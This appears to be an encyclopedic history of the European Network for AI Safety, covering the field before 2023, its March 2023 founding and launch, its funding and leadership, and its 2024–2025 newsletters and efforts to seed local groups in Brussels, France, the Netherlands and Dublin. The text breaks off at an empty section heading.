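# The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS): founding, launch and early history

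## AI safety in Europe before ENAIS

Volunteers founded the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS, pronounced "e-nice") in March 2023 to connect AI safety researchers and local communities across Europe. AI safety is research, policy and community work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. That includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. ENAIS does field-building, which means it tries to increase the number, skill and connections of people in the field rather than doing research itself. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, one of the two discussion sites where most of this history took place, similarly defines field-building as any effort to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community".

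In early 2023 that community was small. Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated the number at about 400 worldwide, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the others worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

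### Local groups and the forums

Newcomers often came to the field through a university, city or national group, usually run by volunteers. Such groups run reading courses, talks and social evenings, and some find desks for their members. Many of the early ones grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. EA Berlin, a large group, lists on its *Effective Altruism Berlin* page an event at least one evening a week, a conference that drew 900 people in 2022, and directions to a shared office. The fundraising organisation Effektiv Spenden rented the 200-square-metre office in May 2021. According to *Introducing TEAMWORK*, the hope was that people would pick up ideas and feedback over coffee or lunch, especially those who worked alone or whose colleagues were elsewhere.

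Groups devoted only to AI safety were newer. The forum's topic page lists a June 2022 announcement from the Harvard AI Safety Team, a September account of how Oxford's student group started, and a December hiring notice from a new Boston initiative.

EA also supplied much of the money, through grantmakers such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Organisers used the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site with roots in the overlapping rationalist community, to announce groups, advertise jobs and retreats, and publish accounts of what had gone wrong. Nearly all the evidence about this period comes from people who posted on these two sites, so any European researchers who worked on AI safety without a link to EA would barely appear in it.

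A beginner could get quite far online. *There should be an AI safety project board* lists an existing introductory curriculum (AGI Safety Fundamentals), self-study exercises, a Slack workspace, and AI Safety Camp, where participants did supervised projects. Effective Thesis found supervisors for bachelor's and master's students. It was less clear where a PhD student or an engineer in industry should go for a project, so the post proposed a board to match people with projects.

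### Berkeley, London and everywhere else

For people who could move, the obvious destination was Berkeley, California. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022), which two local community members wrote for newcomers, lists Redwood Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI among the organisations there. Berkeley also had two shared offices close together downtown. About 140 people had access to one of them, Lightcone, and about 40 worked there in any given week. The offices chose their members selectively, rejected applicants might never learn why, and visitors needed an invitation from a member. Foreigners also needed a visa that allowed them to work in the United States.

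London was the second centre, largely because of DeepMind. In *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, Ryan Kidd (2022) noted several more organisations and potential mentors in and around the city. Kidd suggested building on them with a London copy of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors.

Continental Europe had many candidate cities for a hub, but there was no agreement on which to choose. In March 2022, *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* (mariushobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues, 2022) compared them. Brussels had the EU institutions, Zurich had strong AI research at ETH, and Berlin was cheap and politically useful. The most telling case was Tübingen, in southern Germany, where two of the four authors lived. Its machine-learning faculty was already the largest in Europe by some measures, but Hobbhahn found its research far from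 AI safety and parts of the faculty narrow-minded about the subject. A person there could therefore know many AI researchers but have hardly anyone to talk to about AI safety.

Head counts from 2022 are rough. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season* (2022) described Prague as smaller than London or the Bay Area but probably at least level with any other city on the continent. It counted about 20 people working full-time in or with organisations it considered high-impact, and mentioned a new research group on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A commenter replied that a quick count in Berlin had reached more than 30. Both figures cover effective altruism (EA) work of every kind, including forecasting and disaster preparedness, so the number working on AI safety must have been much lower.

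Not everybody thought the continent needed attention. Jan Kulveit, who was promoting Prague as a hub, commented under the comparison of cities, without giving reasons, that no European AI effort apart from DeepMind was important. Kulveit also warned that starting a community without strong grassroots effort by a local group is somewhere between hard and almost impossible. This is a serious problem for any continental network, because a network can only connect groups that already exist. The imbalance lasted. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a later post, lists five cities where most AI safety talent is concentrated and five honourable mentions, none of them in continental Europe.

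### What isolation cost

Comments under Severin T. Seehrich's January 2023 post *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* describe the difficulties of working alone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) One independent researcher wanted colleagues to share the routine coding for experiments and a reviewer to catch mistakes. Another had spent nine months building skills and a few more doing independent research, and had come close to getting a job at DeepMind or Conjecture, a London start-up. This person got feedback only by chasing it, so progress on ideas was slow and it was hard to tell whether to persist with one or drop it.

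The second researcher was looking for work in London, so these problems were not limited to continental Europe. Living far from a hub presumably made them worse, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Funding had also become tighter. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed many EA projects, collapsed in November 2022. Akash Wasil wrote in the same thread that the roughly two months since then had been especially hard for people seeking independent funding. The organiser of the AI Safety Field Building Hub stopped hiring on 12 November 2022, citing the new funding situation, and reported the project's end on 1 February 2023.

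Even a successful applicant then had an administrative problem, because a grant comes without an employment contract or payroll. An employer of record can solve this by formally employing someone and handling the paperwork while that person works on their own project. Seehrich mentioned that EA Germany offered this service. National funding sources also existed (there is a book of them for charity work in German), but a newcomer had to hear about them from somebody.

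A commenter with a year and a half of experience at the research organisation FAR AI thought the main shortage was of senior researchers rather than connections. Training programmes were turning out junior people, but established organisations could hire only a few of them a year, and the field had too few senior researchers to found new ones. If that is right, a network can help people find a collaborator or a grant, but it does not increase the number of jobs. There is still a case for a network, though the objection limits what anyone should expect from it.

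### Proposals for a coordinator

Seehrich's post, dated 24 January 2023, is the clearest forerunner of ENAIS. Its ideas came from a two-week retreat that Seehrich had organised the month before.

The largest was an umbrella non-profit for AI safety in any country that lacked one. It would serve as a central exchange and make it easier to join the field. Whoever ran it would need skill in operations and finance more than deep knowledge of the research. Seehrich wanted as little administration as possible, and advised founders to check first whether another organisation already provided the same services.

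The cheap version was a single "AGI Safety Coordinator" with no particular authority. The coordinator would know what everyone was doing, publish resources, tell people whom to work with, and connect technical researchers with the policy world. Staff at AI Safety Support, a charity that advised newcomers, already did something similar, but they were known mainly to newcomers. Seehrich wanted a coordinator whom the established organisations would also know and use.

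The third idea was a world map to which coordinators could add themselves. Seehrich could learn from the failure of EA Hub, which had tried to list every member of the EA movement in one directory but was too much trouble for individuals to join. A map of perhaps 200 well-connected people, grouped by location, would need only a handful of maintainers.

Canada had already tried the coordinator model. In *New Canada AI safety and governance community*, Wyatt reported a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022 to connect and expand the field there, and soon had a Slack server, an events calendar and a monthly newsletter. But this was one funded person working in a single country with one legal system, while Europe had dozens of countries and legal systems. Seehrich's umbrella bodies were also national, and neither proposal explained why anyone should organise across the continent.

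### The AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major regulator. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required risk management and human oversight, among other things, for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Most other uses had light obligations or none.

In March 2023 the text of the EU's AI Act was not yet final. EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the Council, where the member governments sit, and of the European Parliament. The Council had settled its position in December 2022, but Parliament did not vote on its own until June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. One of the main unsettled questions was what to do about general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which were also the systems that most worried people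 in AI safety. The Commission had based its draft on the intended use of a system, an approach that fits badly with a model that has many possible uses.

There was therefore limited time to influence the AI Act, and no national group could cover all the institutions involved alone. *European Union AI development and governance partnerships*, an EA Forum post, argued more generally that it would be useful to have EAs able to influence what the EU did on AI. The founders of ENAIS cited the Act and the ease of travelling to events within the Schengen area as reasons for making their network European.

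### The Berlin retreat

The AI Safety Europe Retreat, held near Berlin from 30 March to 2 April 2023, is the best contemporary evidence that people in Europe wanted to meet. Carolin Basilowski and Magdalena Wache organised it with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. They invited applications from people in Europe who worked on AI safety or intended to, and planned for 40 to 80 participants. The retreat was full by 9 January. Attendance was free, and most people slept in dormitories.

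Sixty-seven people came. About half were students and half were working, and all but one lived in Europe, mostly in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Technical research was the most common focus, which suggests that most of them did not come because of the AI Act. The event was an unconference, so participants filled an empty timetable with their own talks, discussions and workshops, usually for 10 to 20 people. Some slots were kept free for one-to-one conversations, which many participants rated as the most valuable part.

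Wache published the results on the EA Forum. Participants reported an average of 6.7 new connections, defined on the feedback form as people working on AI safety whom they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as spending half an hour commenting on a draft. This is a sensible measure, but it reflects how participants felt at the end of an enjoyable weekend. Wache also guessed that about 50 more qualified people would have applied if applications had stayed open longer.

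A commenter asked why established researchers would travel to Germany to meet juniors when they could contact each other directly. Wache answered that most new contacts make little difference, but an occasional one matters a great deal. Wache added that a call with a stranger seems to need a reason, whereas people at an event can just start talking. Such chances were rare in continental Europe, where AI safety people were, in Wache's words, "scattered across many locations".

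Four months later Wache asked what had come of it, and 36 people replied:

| Reported effect | People |
|---|---|
| Made connections they found useful | 26 |
| Got a better picture of the field | 13 |
| Started research collaborations with people from the retreat | 7 |
| Applied to SERI MATS as a result | 5 |
| Started field-building projects | 4 |

One more person had left a job to move into AI safety. Nine people had announced projects at the retreat. Wache had expected perhaps five of them to follow through, but more than nine people started projects.

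These numbers are uncertain because only 54% of participants answered, and those who benefited from the weekend had more reason to reply. The survey was a single free-text question, and Wache described the categories used to sort the answers as "pretty subjective". The numbers could also be too low, since people forget to mention things in a free-text box. Wache left out projects that respondents said they would have started anyway, but there was no comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Even if all 31 people who did not reply gained nothing, 39% of the participants made a useful connection and 10% began a collaboration, possibly with one another. That is still a good result for a cheap weekend, if the respondents were right that the weekend caused these outcomes.

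ENAIS did none of this. Esben Kran (2023) presented the network in *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* on 22 March, more than two months after the retreat had filled up and eight days before it began. Neither Basilowski nor Wache is among the nine people thanked in the announcement. The retreat shows that there was demand for what ENAIS proposed to do, but not whether ENAIS could meet it, and *Scaling AI safety in Europe* was still arguing for a European coordination network in 2025.

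## The founding and launch, March and April 2023

When Kran announced ENAIS on 22 March 2023, it had no paid staff and no money to hire any. The same announcement appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong in the same minute. It described ENAIS as a central point where researchers and community organisers in Europe could find opportunities and events near them.

The founders thought that Europe's AI safety groups interacted too little. Readers of the EA Forum probably needed little persuading, because isolated researchers had described their difficulties under Seehrich's post two months earlier, and the Berlin retreat had filled up in January. But Kran gives no example of two groups that duplicated work because they had never spoken, and no figures on how much the groups interacted. Without that baseline, it would be hard to tell later whether they had begun to interact more.

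The announcement describes AI safety work in Europe as too "decentralized" and ENAIS as a "decentralized" effort to fix that. The two uses are compatible because the founders wanted information to travel better between groups but claimed no authority over how any group ran itself. Members could organise their own events under the ENAIS name, with help from other members. Kran does not explain who would decide whether an event could use the name.

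### Why Europe

Seehrich had proposed umbrella bodies for single countries, whereas ENAIS would work across Europe. Kran gave three reasons for the wider scope: a European organisation could deal better with local issues such as the EU's AI Act, its members would collaborate more smoothly, and free travel within the Schengen area would make events easier to organise.

The AI Act is the best of these, because one set of institutions was writing a law for 27 countries and people in all of them had a reason to care about the result. But Parliament voted in June, so a quarterly newsletter could reach its readers perhaps once before the vote. The negotiations that followed left a little more time.

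Free travel within the Schengen area is a good argument for holding events in cities like Berlin or Prague rather than London. Someone in Prague can spend a weekend in Berlin without a visa or a border check, and a foreigner with a Schengen visa can usually do the same. Schengen does not include the UK, which had Europe's largest cluster of AI safety organisations, or Serbia, the home of one of the organisers, Dušan D. Nešić. In the comments on *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, a later Manifund appeal to fund an office in Belgrade, Nešić wrote that a UK visa took at least about three months to get, unless one paid roughly £250 to speed it up.

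Kran does not say why collaboration would be smoother within Europe. The obvious guess is short distances and similar working hours, but these would justify a national network just as well.

### What ENAIS offered

The announcement lists five things that ENAIS "organize[s] / create[s]":

- a website, with a map on the front page that links to AI safety hubs and field-building resources across Europe
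- a quarterly newsletter on what field-builders and researchers in continental Europe should know about
- a professional network, and a database of the people and organisations working on AI safety
- events, and one-to-one career advice for people moving into AI safety or between roles within it
- support for people who want to create a similar organisation in another region

The present tense slightly overstates what was in place at launch. The website and the map existed, and so did some form of the database, because Kran promised to email people who had already given their details so that they could update them. But the only event with a date was the launch itself, and Kran does not say who would give the career advice or how many people they could see. Offering to help other regions copy ENAIS was ambitious for an organisation with no track record, although it required little more than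 an email address and some volunteers' time.

The main strength of the whole list is that a few people with other jobs could plausibly keep all of it going. On the map, green markers stood for AI safety groups and blue ones for individual researchers or smaller groups. The map needed the least work, since anyone could add to it, but somebody would still have to notice when a group had stopped meeting or a researcher had moved away.

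Kran was more tentative about the next set of plans. ENAIS hoped to support new communities and coworking spaces, and to help independent researchers with practical matters such as finding funding or an employer of record. Some people in Europe might have used this help. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, a participant's account of the Berlin weekend, mentions independent researchers with grants among the attendees.

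ENAIS also intended to use its members' expertise to influence policy proposals such as the AI Act, by making it easier for policymakers and technical researchers to find each other. This is the least convincing part of the plan. An official who wanted a technical expert would first have to hear of ENAIS, and would then have to join it to see the members who had chosen not to appear publicly. Kran describes no way of approaching officials. The announcement mentions communication with policymakers only later, among projects that future directors might take on.

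Those possible projects also included coordinating events, reaching out to researchers, community incubation (helping new groups through their first months) and regranting. A regranter receives money from a larger funder and passes it on in smaller grants, which can work well if the regranter knows local people the funder doesn't. Regranting also requires a willing funder, and ENAIS did not yet have enough money to pay a director.

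The announcement doesn't clearly separate plans from possibilities. It describes support for establishing communities as a plan and, a few paragraphs later, community incubation as a possibility, though the two are nearly the same. The five listed offers come closest to promises, and readers could reasonably have expected ENAIS to deliver them, but it would be unfair to treat every item in the announcement that way.

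### Joining the network

People joined by filling in an online form about their interests, location and openness to collaboration. ENAIS then added them to the database, where they could choose to be visible only to other members. The announcement mentions no fee, vote or duties.

Kran said the database was meant to show which organisations were working on AI safety across Europe and to help people find talent and collaborators in their own city, including co-workers and co-founders for a start-up or non-profit.

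The second purpose depends on many people joining. If five people in Vienna work on AI safety and only one of them joins, that person learns nothing about the other four. The earliest members therefore get the least from a directory, and organisers have to persuade them to join anyway. Seehrich had warned that EA Hub failed because of the effort of joining, and had suggested mapping only well-connected people. ENAIS took the harder approach of inviting everybody.

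A commenter on the EA Forum soon reported the first problem, calling the form "rather unusable on mobile" and saying they had lost about ten minutes to it. They suggested saving answers automatically or splitting the form into stages. This was a single report and the problem was easy to fix, but it was the kind of nuisance Seehrich had warned about. The commenter was a supporter who had begun by congratulating the founders, and someone less keen might have closed the page without telling anyone.

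### The coordination board

Kran called the people running ENAIS the "coordination board" and described them as a decentralised group of temporary volunteers across Europe. They expected to hand over to one or more permanent directors, who would take ownership of the organisation and set its long-term direction with guidance from a board. The announcement does not list the volunteers, and it mentions no budget, funder or registered legal entity.

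Readers could express interest in a seat on the future board or in an executive job. Kran promised to notify people once ENAIS had funding and could open the positions, but told them "don't quit your job yet!" and warned that this might take several months.

This was honest, and letting the people who would do the work choose the strategy was sensible. But it created a circular problem. The directors were supposed to develop the strategy, ENAIS needed money to hire them, and a funder would normally want to see a strategy before providing that money. The volunteers could get around this by showing that the cheap services worked, but that would take time, and the organisers about whom anything is known had other commitments.

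### Who started it

The announcement attributes the founding to "European AI safety researchers and field-builders" but does not name anyone as a founder. Evidence of varying strength from other sources points to three people.

Esben Kran published the announcement. Kran's own biography on the website of the research organisation Apart, *Esben Kran*, lists Kran as Apart's founder and director and a board member of both ENAIS and Effective Altruism Denmark. Kran had studied cognitive science and travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022 to look for a career in brain-computer interfaces. Conversations there with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs led Kran to found Apart instead.

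Apart's work was good preparation for ENAIS because it gave Kran practice in organising scattered people and sending them news. Apart runs short research competitions, or hackathons, in which newcomers try out AI safety research, mostly online. Kran's LessWrong profile lists the results of two hackathons in the first two months of 2023 and a weekly series of AI safety updates that January.

Dušan D. Nešić was very probably a co-author of the announcement, since the EA Forum profile *Dušan D. Nešić (Dushan)* lists it among Nešić's posts. Nešić had launched EA Serbia in October 2022. In January 2023 Nešić announced that year's summer fellowship at PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. The profile also describes earlier work in China, where Nešić helped clubs open in new cities and universities and built communities without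 funds, which was useful experience for a new network like ENAIS. Nešić claims the title of founder in the Belgrade funding appeal on Manifund. Applicants for funding have a reason to present their record well, but the claim fits the other evidence.

The third is Teun van der Weij. *Teun van der Weij*, a profile by the mentoring programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS), credits him with co-founding ENAIS before he joined the programme's winter 2024 cohort. It does not describe what he did at ENAIS.

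None of the three is among the nine people whom the announcement thanks for being involved. This would be expected if all three helped to write it, since authors do not usually thank themselves, but van der Weij's part in the writing is only a guess. The nine are Richard Annilo, Tomas Bueno Momčilović, Per Ivar Friborg, Gergő Gáspár, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Jesse Hoogland, Georgios Kaklamanos, Walter Laurito and Karl von Wendt. It would be a mistake to call them all founders, because the announcement does not describe their roles, which could have ranged from attending every meeting to commenting once on a draft. Some of them may have sat on the coordination board.

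A little is known about what a few of them were doing around that time. Hoogland was a scholar in the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS, in a group that studied deceptive AI. During the programme, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems change during training, which led to two conferences and a research agenda, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. In a comment collected in the forum profile *Per Ivar Friborg*, Friborg recalls a 2022 meeting in London of EA student group organisers, several of whom wanted a shared library of student projects. Their idea reflected, on a smaller scale, the same wish to spare each group from starting from nothing. Hoelscher-Obermaier lists the roles of co-director and research lead at Apart in *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*, but the profile is undated, so the appointment could be later than the launch.

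Kran, Nešić, van der Weij and Gáspár were still with ENAIS in October 2025, when *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025) listed them as board members. Gáspár had by then also served as executive director.

### The launch event and first reactions

ENAIS scheduled its launch for the evening of Wednesday 5 April, three days after the Berlin retreat ended. The announcement includes a sign-up link but no venue, so the event was presumably online. The organisers planned a one-hour programme, with a brief overview of ENAIS and ways to get involved, followed by short talks by communities from around Europe on what was going on in their countries, and then time to socialise. The talks were the most promising part because groups could hear directly what others were doing in other countries, an exchange the founders thought was missing.

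After the announcement came out, the organisers moved the event to 20:00 because it would have overlapped with another one. An audio version of the post still has the original time, 19:00 to 20:00 CET. Central Europe had switched to summer time on 26 March, so "CET" was strictly an hour off, although most readers would have taken it to mean local time.

The announcement has 124 points on the EA Forum, more than any other post listed on Nešić's profile, including the one on the launch of EA Serbia, which has 73. Fewer than 124 people probably voted, since votes from established users count for more. On LessWrong the announcement has only 19 points and no comments, though that is still the highest score among the posts on Kran's profile there.

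There was little discussion, with only three comments on the EA Forum version. The person who had struggled with the form also thought ENAIS was a great idea and looked forward to working with it, and another commenter was happy to see more collaboration within Europe. Neither asked harder questions, such as who would pay for ENAIS or why it should succeed where EA Hub had not.

ENAIS does not seem to have published how many people came to the launch event or how many had joined the network by the end of that spring. The forum scores show that the idea was popular among people who already read about AI safety, but not how many cities had enough members for the database to be useful.

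## From a directory to support for local organisers, mid-2023 to early 2025

ENAIS left very little public record for more than a year after the launch event. It opened its own EA Forum account only in August 2024, and most of the dated evidence about its work comes from after that.

Almost the only evidence from the gap is one line in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023), a November 2023 account of the first meetings between AI safety groups in the Netherlands, in which ENAIS took part. HenningB and Herbert had asked every group for its main news of recent months, and they reported that ENAIS had received funding for part-time salaries, prioritised its work and launched various field-building projects. ENAIS presumably supplied this news itself, but it had little reason to tell a few colleagues about a grant it hadn't received.

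The first money therefore arrived within eight months of the launch, which fits Kran's warning that it might take several months. It is not known who gave the money, how much they gave, who was paid or from what date. The Long-Term Future Fund is a plausible guess, since it had paid for the Berlin retreat and the Canadian coordinator. It's also unclear what legal form ENAIS had, if any. A small project can take a grant without one, through a member or another charity.

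### The people in charge in 2024

A 2024 post by Gergő Gáspár about starting a group in Brussels contains the first full list of the people running ENAIS. Gáspár and Manuel Allgaier were co-directors, and Teun van der Weij, then a MATS scholar, was on the staff. The board consisted of Esben Kran, Dušan D. Nešić and Jonathan Claybrough, who also sat on the board of EffiSciences. The volunteers of 2023 had hoped to hand over to roughly this arrangement.

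Both directors were experienced organisers. Allgaier had run EA Germany, EA Berlin and the 2022 EAGxBerlin conference. Gáspár recounts in the introduction to a blog for community builders that he had studied psychology and began organising EA meetups in 2019. A university club he founded in 2021 grew into EA Hungary, and an AI safety group split off from it in 2022.

Gáspár still led that group, AI Safety Hungary, while he directed ENAIS. In September 2024 he and colleagues launched Amplify, a marketing agency that had worked with about 40 organisations by January 2025. *Growing together*, the Hungarian groups' report for 2024, names EA Funds and the EA Infrastructure Fund as the sources of their salaries. That money was for the Hungarian work, so it does not show who funded ENAIS.

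By early 2025 Gáspár was signing as "Director" rather than co-director. ENAIS does not appear to have explained when or why Allgaier stepped down.

### Newsletters, calls and the directory

The launch announcement had addressed researchers and organisers equally. What ENAIS added in 2024 was mostly for organisers.

In June 2024 Gáspár, who posts on the EA Forum as gergo, published *Set up an AIS newsletter for your group in 10 minutes* ("AIS" is short for AI safety). He would write a monthly newsletter for beginners, which local organisers could copy, adjust and send to their groups' members. He had noticed at conferences that few people knew of the many good AI safety newsletters that already existed. Organisers could use their groups' existing mailing lists to reach people who would never subscribe to anything else.

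Gáspár's own group, AI Safety Hungary, sent its June 2024 newsletter to 247 people, of whom 167 opened it and 21 clicked a link. By December it had 530 recipients, of whom 357 opened it and 33 clicked a link. That is a decent result for ten minutes of an organiser's time, even if most readers didn't click anything. Gáspár asked other groups to copy him in when they sent theirs so that he could count how many used the template, but he seems not to have published a figure.

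In November 2024, ENAIS announced a second newsletter, this one for organisers, and admitted that the announcement was late. The sixth issue, *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025), came out on 17 February 2025, so the first probably appeared around September 2024 if Gáspár published monthly. With the sixth issue, he moved the newsletter to Substack and renamed it the Fieldbuilders Newsletter.

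That issue is mostly a list of things to pass on:

- ten conferences and retreats, nine of them in Europe, with most of the application deadlines
- fellowships and courses, including one in AI journalism and one for junior researchers in Africa
- two senior vacancies, at the Cambridge AI safety hub and at LISA
- an invitation to start a new city or national organisation
- a much-discussed forum post on whether the strategic situation had changed, and other reading
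- news that AI Safety Berlin had started, with no funding and on its organisers' own time

Seven of the ten events were EA events. Gáspár repeated his "usual line" that people interested in AI safety but not in EA were welcome at them, because he had met several group members who did not know this. He also pointed readers to weekly lists, since a monthly one can go out of date quickly. The Cambridge vacancy, for example, closed four days after the issue came out. In April, in *Funding and job opportunities, events, and thoughts on professionals* (2025), he stopped labelling issues by month because he often failed to finish them before the month ended.

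Organisers could also talk to each other directly. ENAIS announced monthly calls for European field-builders, beginning with a 25-minute call on 26 November 2024. By February 2025 it was running them with AI Safety Collab, a programme in which local groups run the same course. Organisers could use the ENAIS Slack workspace for longer discussions and to suggest items for the newsletter.

Each issue of the newsletter still linked to the 2023 directory and map at the bottom. Gáspár asked organisers to invite their members to join the directory and gave them a template email. This was a better way to fill it than waiting for strangers to find the form, since an invitation from one's own group is harder to ignore. It's not known how many people signed up.

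There was a good case for concentrating on organisers, because ENAIS had a few part-time staff and an hour spent helping an organiser could benefit everyone in that person's group. But a researcher in a town with no group got much less from the change, and helping such people had been one of the main reasons for having a European network. Gáspár said that so little was written for field-builders because there were not many of them.

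### AI Safety Brussels

The other way to reach people without a group was to start one, which ENAIS called seeding. This meant finding founders, advisers and funders for a new city or national organisation.

The best-documented attempt is AI Safety Brussels. According to Gáspár, several think tanks in the city already did good work on AI safety, but no established group had paid staff to bring people together or reach students and professionals. ENAIS and members of EA Belgium proposed to start one. Two of the people involved knew the country well: Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who organised EA Brussels, and Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, an independent AI policy researcher. They asked possible founders, volunteers, advisers and funders to fill in an expression-of-interest form. The founders would decide the group's strategy and name.

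Gáspár wrote most about courses for professionals. He argued that AI safety organisations and the EU's new AI Office both lacked senior staff, and that few groups tried to recruit experienced people. Brussels had plenty of senior people working on AI safety, but they were too busy to teach. A funded organiser could draw on their network to make a course attractive to other professionals, and could introduce hundreds of them to the subject every year.

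This seems optimistic given the Hungarian figures. AI Safety Hungary had the equivalent of about two full-time staff in 2024 and received 359 applications for its courses, but only 63 led to a completed course. "Hundreds per year" is plausible as a count of people who hear about AI safety and apply, but much less plausible as a count of those who finish a course.

The second idea was to help students start university groups. Gáspár knew of none in Brussels. His Hungarian colleagues had recently tried this with two EA groups. The one in Budapest ran a course for eight people and then went dormant, and the one in Pécs lasted no more than a semester because its organisers moved away. Student groups clearly needed help after they had started, and a paid organiser in the same city might have been able to find replacements.

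He was least sure about events. An organiser in Washington had told ENAIS that invitation-only dinners for policy people were valuable. But staff at the Brussels think tanks seemed to know each other already, so ENAIS was still asking its contacts whether anyone wanted more events.

Gáspár ruled out lobbying. The group would not, for instance, seek meetings with people at the European Parliament, because the think tanks were better placed to do that. This role was much more modest than the one ENAIS had planned in 2023, and probably wiser for newcomers with no record in policy.

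He also wrote that the risks were "significantly higher" than for groups in other cities because Brussels is important in AI policy. He did not say what the risks were, but the most obvious is that a careless organiser could annoy officials and make them less willing to listen to the established think tanks. ENAIS sought advice from experienced organisers and local policy professionals, and invited others to look for flaws in its strategy. Gáspár especially wanted to hear from anyone who had thought carefully about the plan and believed the group would do more harm than good, and he offered an anonymous form. That was sensible, since someone at a think tank might not want to criticise the plan in public, but it means outsiders can't tell what objections he received.

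The public response was friendly. A former participant in the EU Technical Policy Fellowship, an eight-week training programme, commented with an offer to introduce ENAIS to its organisers. The commenter wrote that the programme accepted 12 of about 300 applicants, and that many of those accepted then spent six months at a think tank or civil society organisation. These figures support Gáspár's case better than anything in his own post, because nearly 290 people who wanted training in EU AI policy did not get a place.

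ENAIS then invited expressions of interest from possible executive directors in December 2024. It hoped to start the first programmes in early 2025 and to pay the director €80,000 to €120,000 a year before tax, but it did not yet have the funding. No founder or launch seems to have followed. In October 2025, gergo and ENAIS gave examples of groups that ENAIS had helped to seed, and Brussels was not among them.

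BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, met part of the demand for events in Brussels. By August 2025 it was advertising its first community gathering there, *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*. That December, 62 people attended its *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, an evening of talks on whether the EU could shape AI safety worldwide. In 2026, 79 people attended *Smarter Attacks, Stronger Defence*, a cybersecurity panel held by the Brussels AGI Collective, a group BlueDot supported. Neither organisation mentioned ENAIS. So people in Brussels did want more events, which Gáspár had been unsure about.

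### The search for founders

ENAIS published a nearly identical call for France, *Executive Director for AIS France*, at about the same time as the one for Brussels. The pay was lower, at €55,000 to €80,000, but ENAIS calculated that take-home pay would be the same in both places, about €42,000 to €62,000.

Both calls sought interested candidates before ENAIS had funding for the roles. If ENAIS found a funder, it might hold an open hiring round. Otherwise, it would help the best candidates apply for grants themselves. This was a reasonable way around the circular problem ENAIS had faced in 2023 over hiring its own directors, because a list of interested people takes little effort to collect and gives a funder something to judge. However, a good candidate with a secure job may not wait for a role that might never be funded.

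Early in 2025, *Start an AIS safety field-building organization at the city or national level* extended ENAIS's offer to every location. ENAIS would help founders with fundraising, strategy, mentoring and contacts. It gave priority to people who might eventually spend at least 20 hours a week on the work, and referred university groups to Kairos, another field-building organisation. Gáspár particularly wanted mid-career and senior professionals, who he thought would attract others with similar experience.

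A commenter called this perhaps the safest way to start an AI safety organisation, because the model was already proven. That is fair for running courses and meetups, but finding someone to pay the organiser was harder.

### The Netherlands

The Netherlands already had many local AI safety groups before ENAIS looked for someone to lead a national one. HenningB and Herbert reported in 2023 that 162 people had completed local AI safety courses in five cities, and that a WhatsApp community had 115 members. They also wrote that the groups had planned to form working groups on shared problems, such as what people should do after an introductory course. By the second meeting it was clear that nobody had the time, so the groups decided to only exchange information.

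In late February or March 2025, Gáspár, Landes and colleagues published *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, inviting expressions of interest in a paid national organising role. Of the seven signatories, only Gáspár signed for ENAIS. The others included James Herbert of EA Netherlands, who had co-written the 2023 account, and the founders of groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. The director would support at least nine existing local groups for a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000, but funding had again not been secured. This call also included measures of success, such as how many people entered research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety careers.

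The organisation was founded as the Dutch Network for AI Safety. It was due to launch at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening held jointly with EA Netherlands, for which 37 people had signed up by September 2025. Dennis Howell, the head of operations at ENAIS, was one of its founders, and the directory *In-person AI safety communities* describes it as a collaboration with ENAIS. ENAIS therefore probably helped start the national body. Other people built the local groups that the Dutch network was meant to support, and some of those groups were running courses well over a year before the call. It is not public whether Howell came forward through the form or whether anyone found money for the salary.

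### Dublin

ENAIS's role in AI Safety Dublin is harder to establish. *Growing together* states that AI Safety Hungary and ENAIS "facilitated the starting" of the group, and ENAIS later wrote that it had helped to seed it. The two accounts are not independent, because Gáspár led both organisations in 2024.

AI Safety Dublin's team page lists Gáspár and three others: Ojasvi, who runs a consultancy on the fairness of AI models; Toma, a data scientist; and Urja, who had recently completed a PhD on how machine-learning models in healthcare work internally. The page doesn't name a founder, but the contact address belongs to Ojasvi's consultancy. The website's list of past activities begins with a course on AI alignment in March 2024, followed by a policy course in July, another alignment course in August and a meetup in January 2025. The website puts the size of the community at more than 200.

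The Hungarian group began experimenting with joint courses only in the summer of 2024, and later named Dublin as one of its partners. The first Dublin course therefore came before the joint courses, and about nine months before the public search for founders. Gáspár may well have advised the organisers from the start. Most likely, people in Ireland ran the group while Gáspár and his colleagues contributed experience and some of the course administration.

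### A Latin American counterpart

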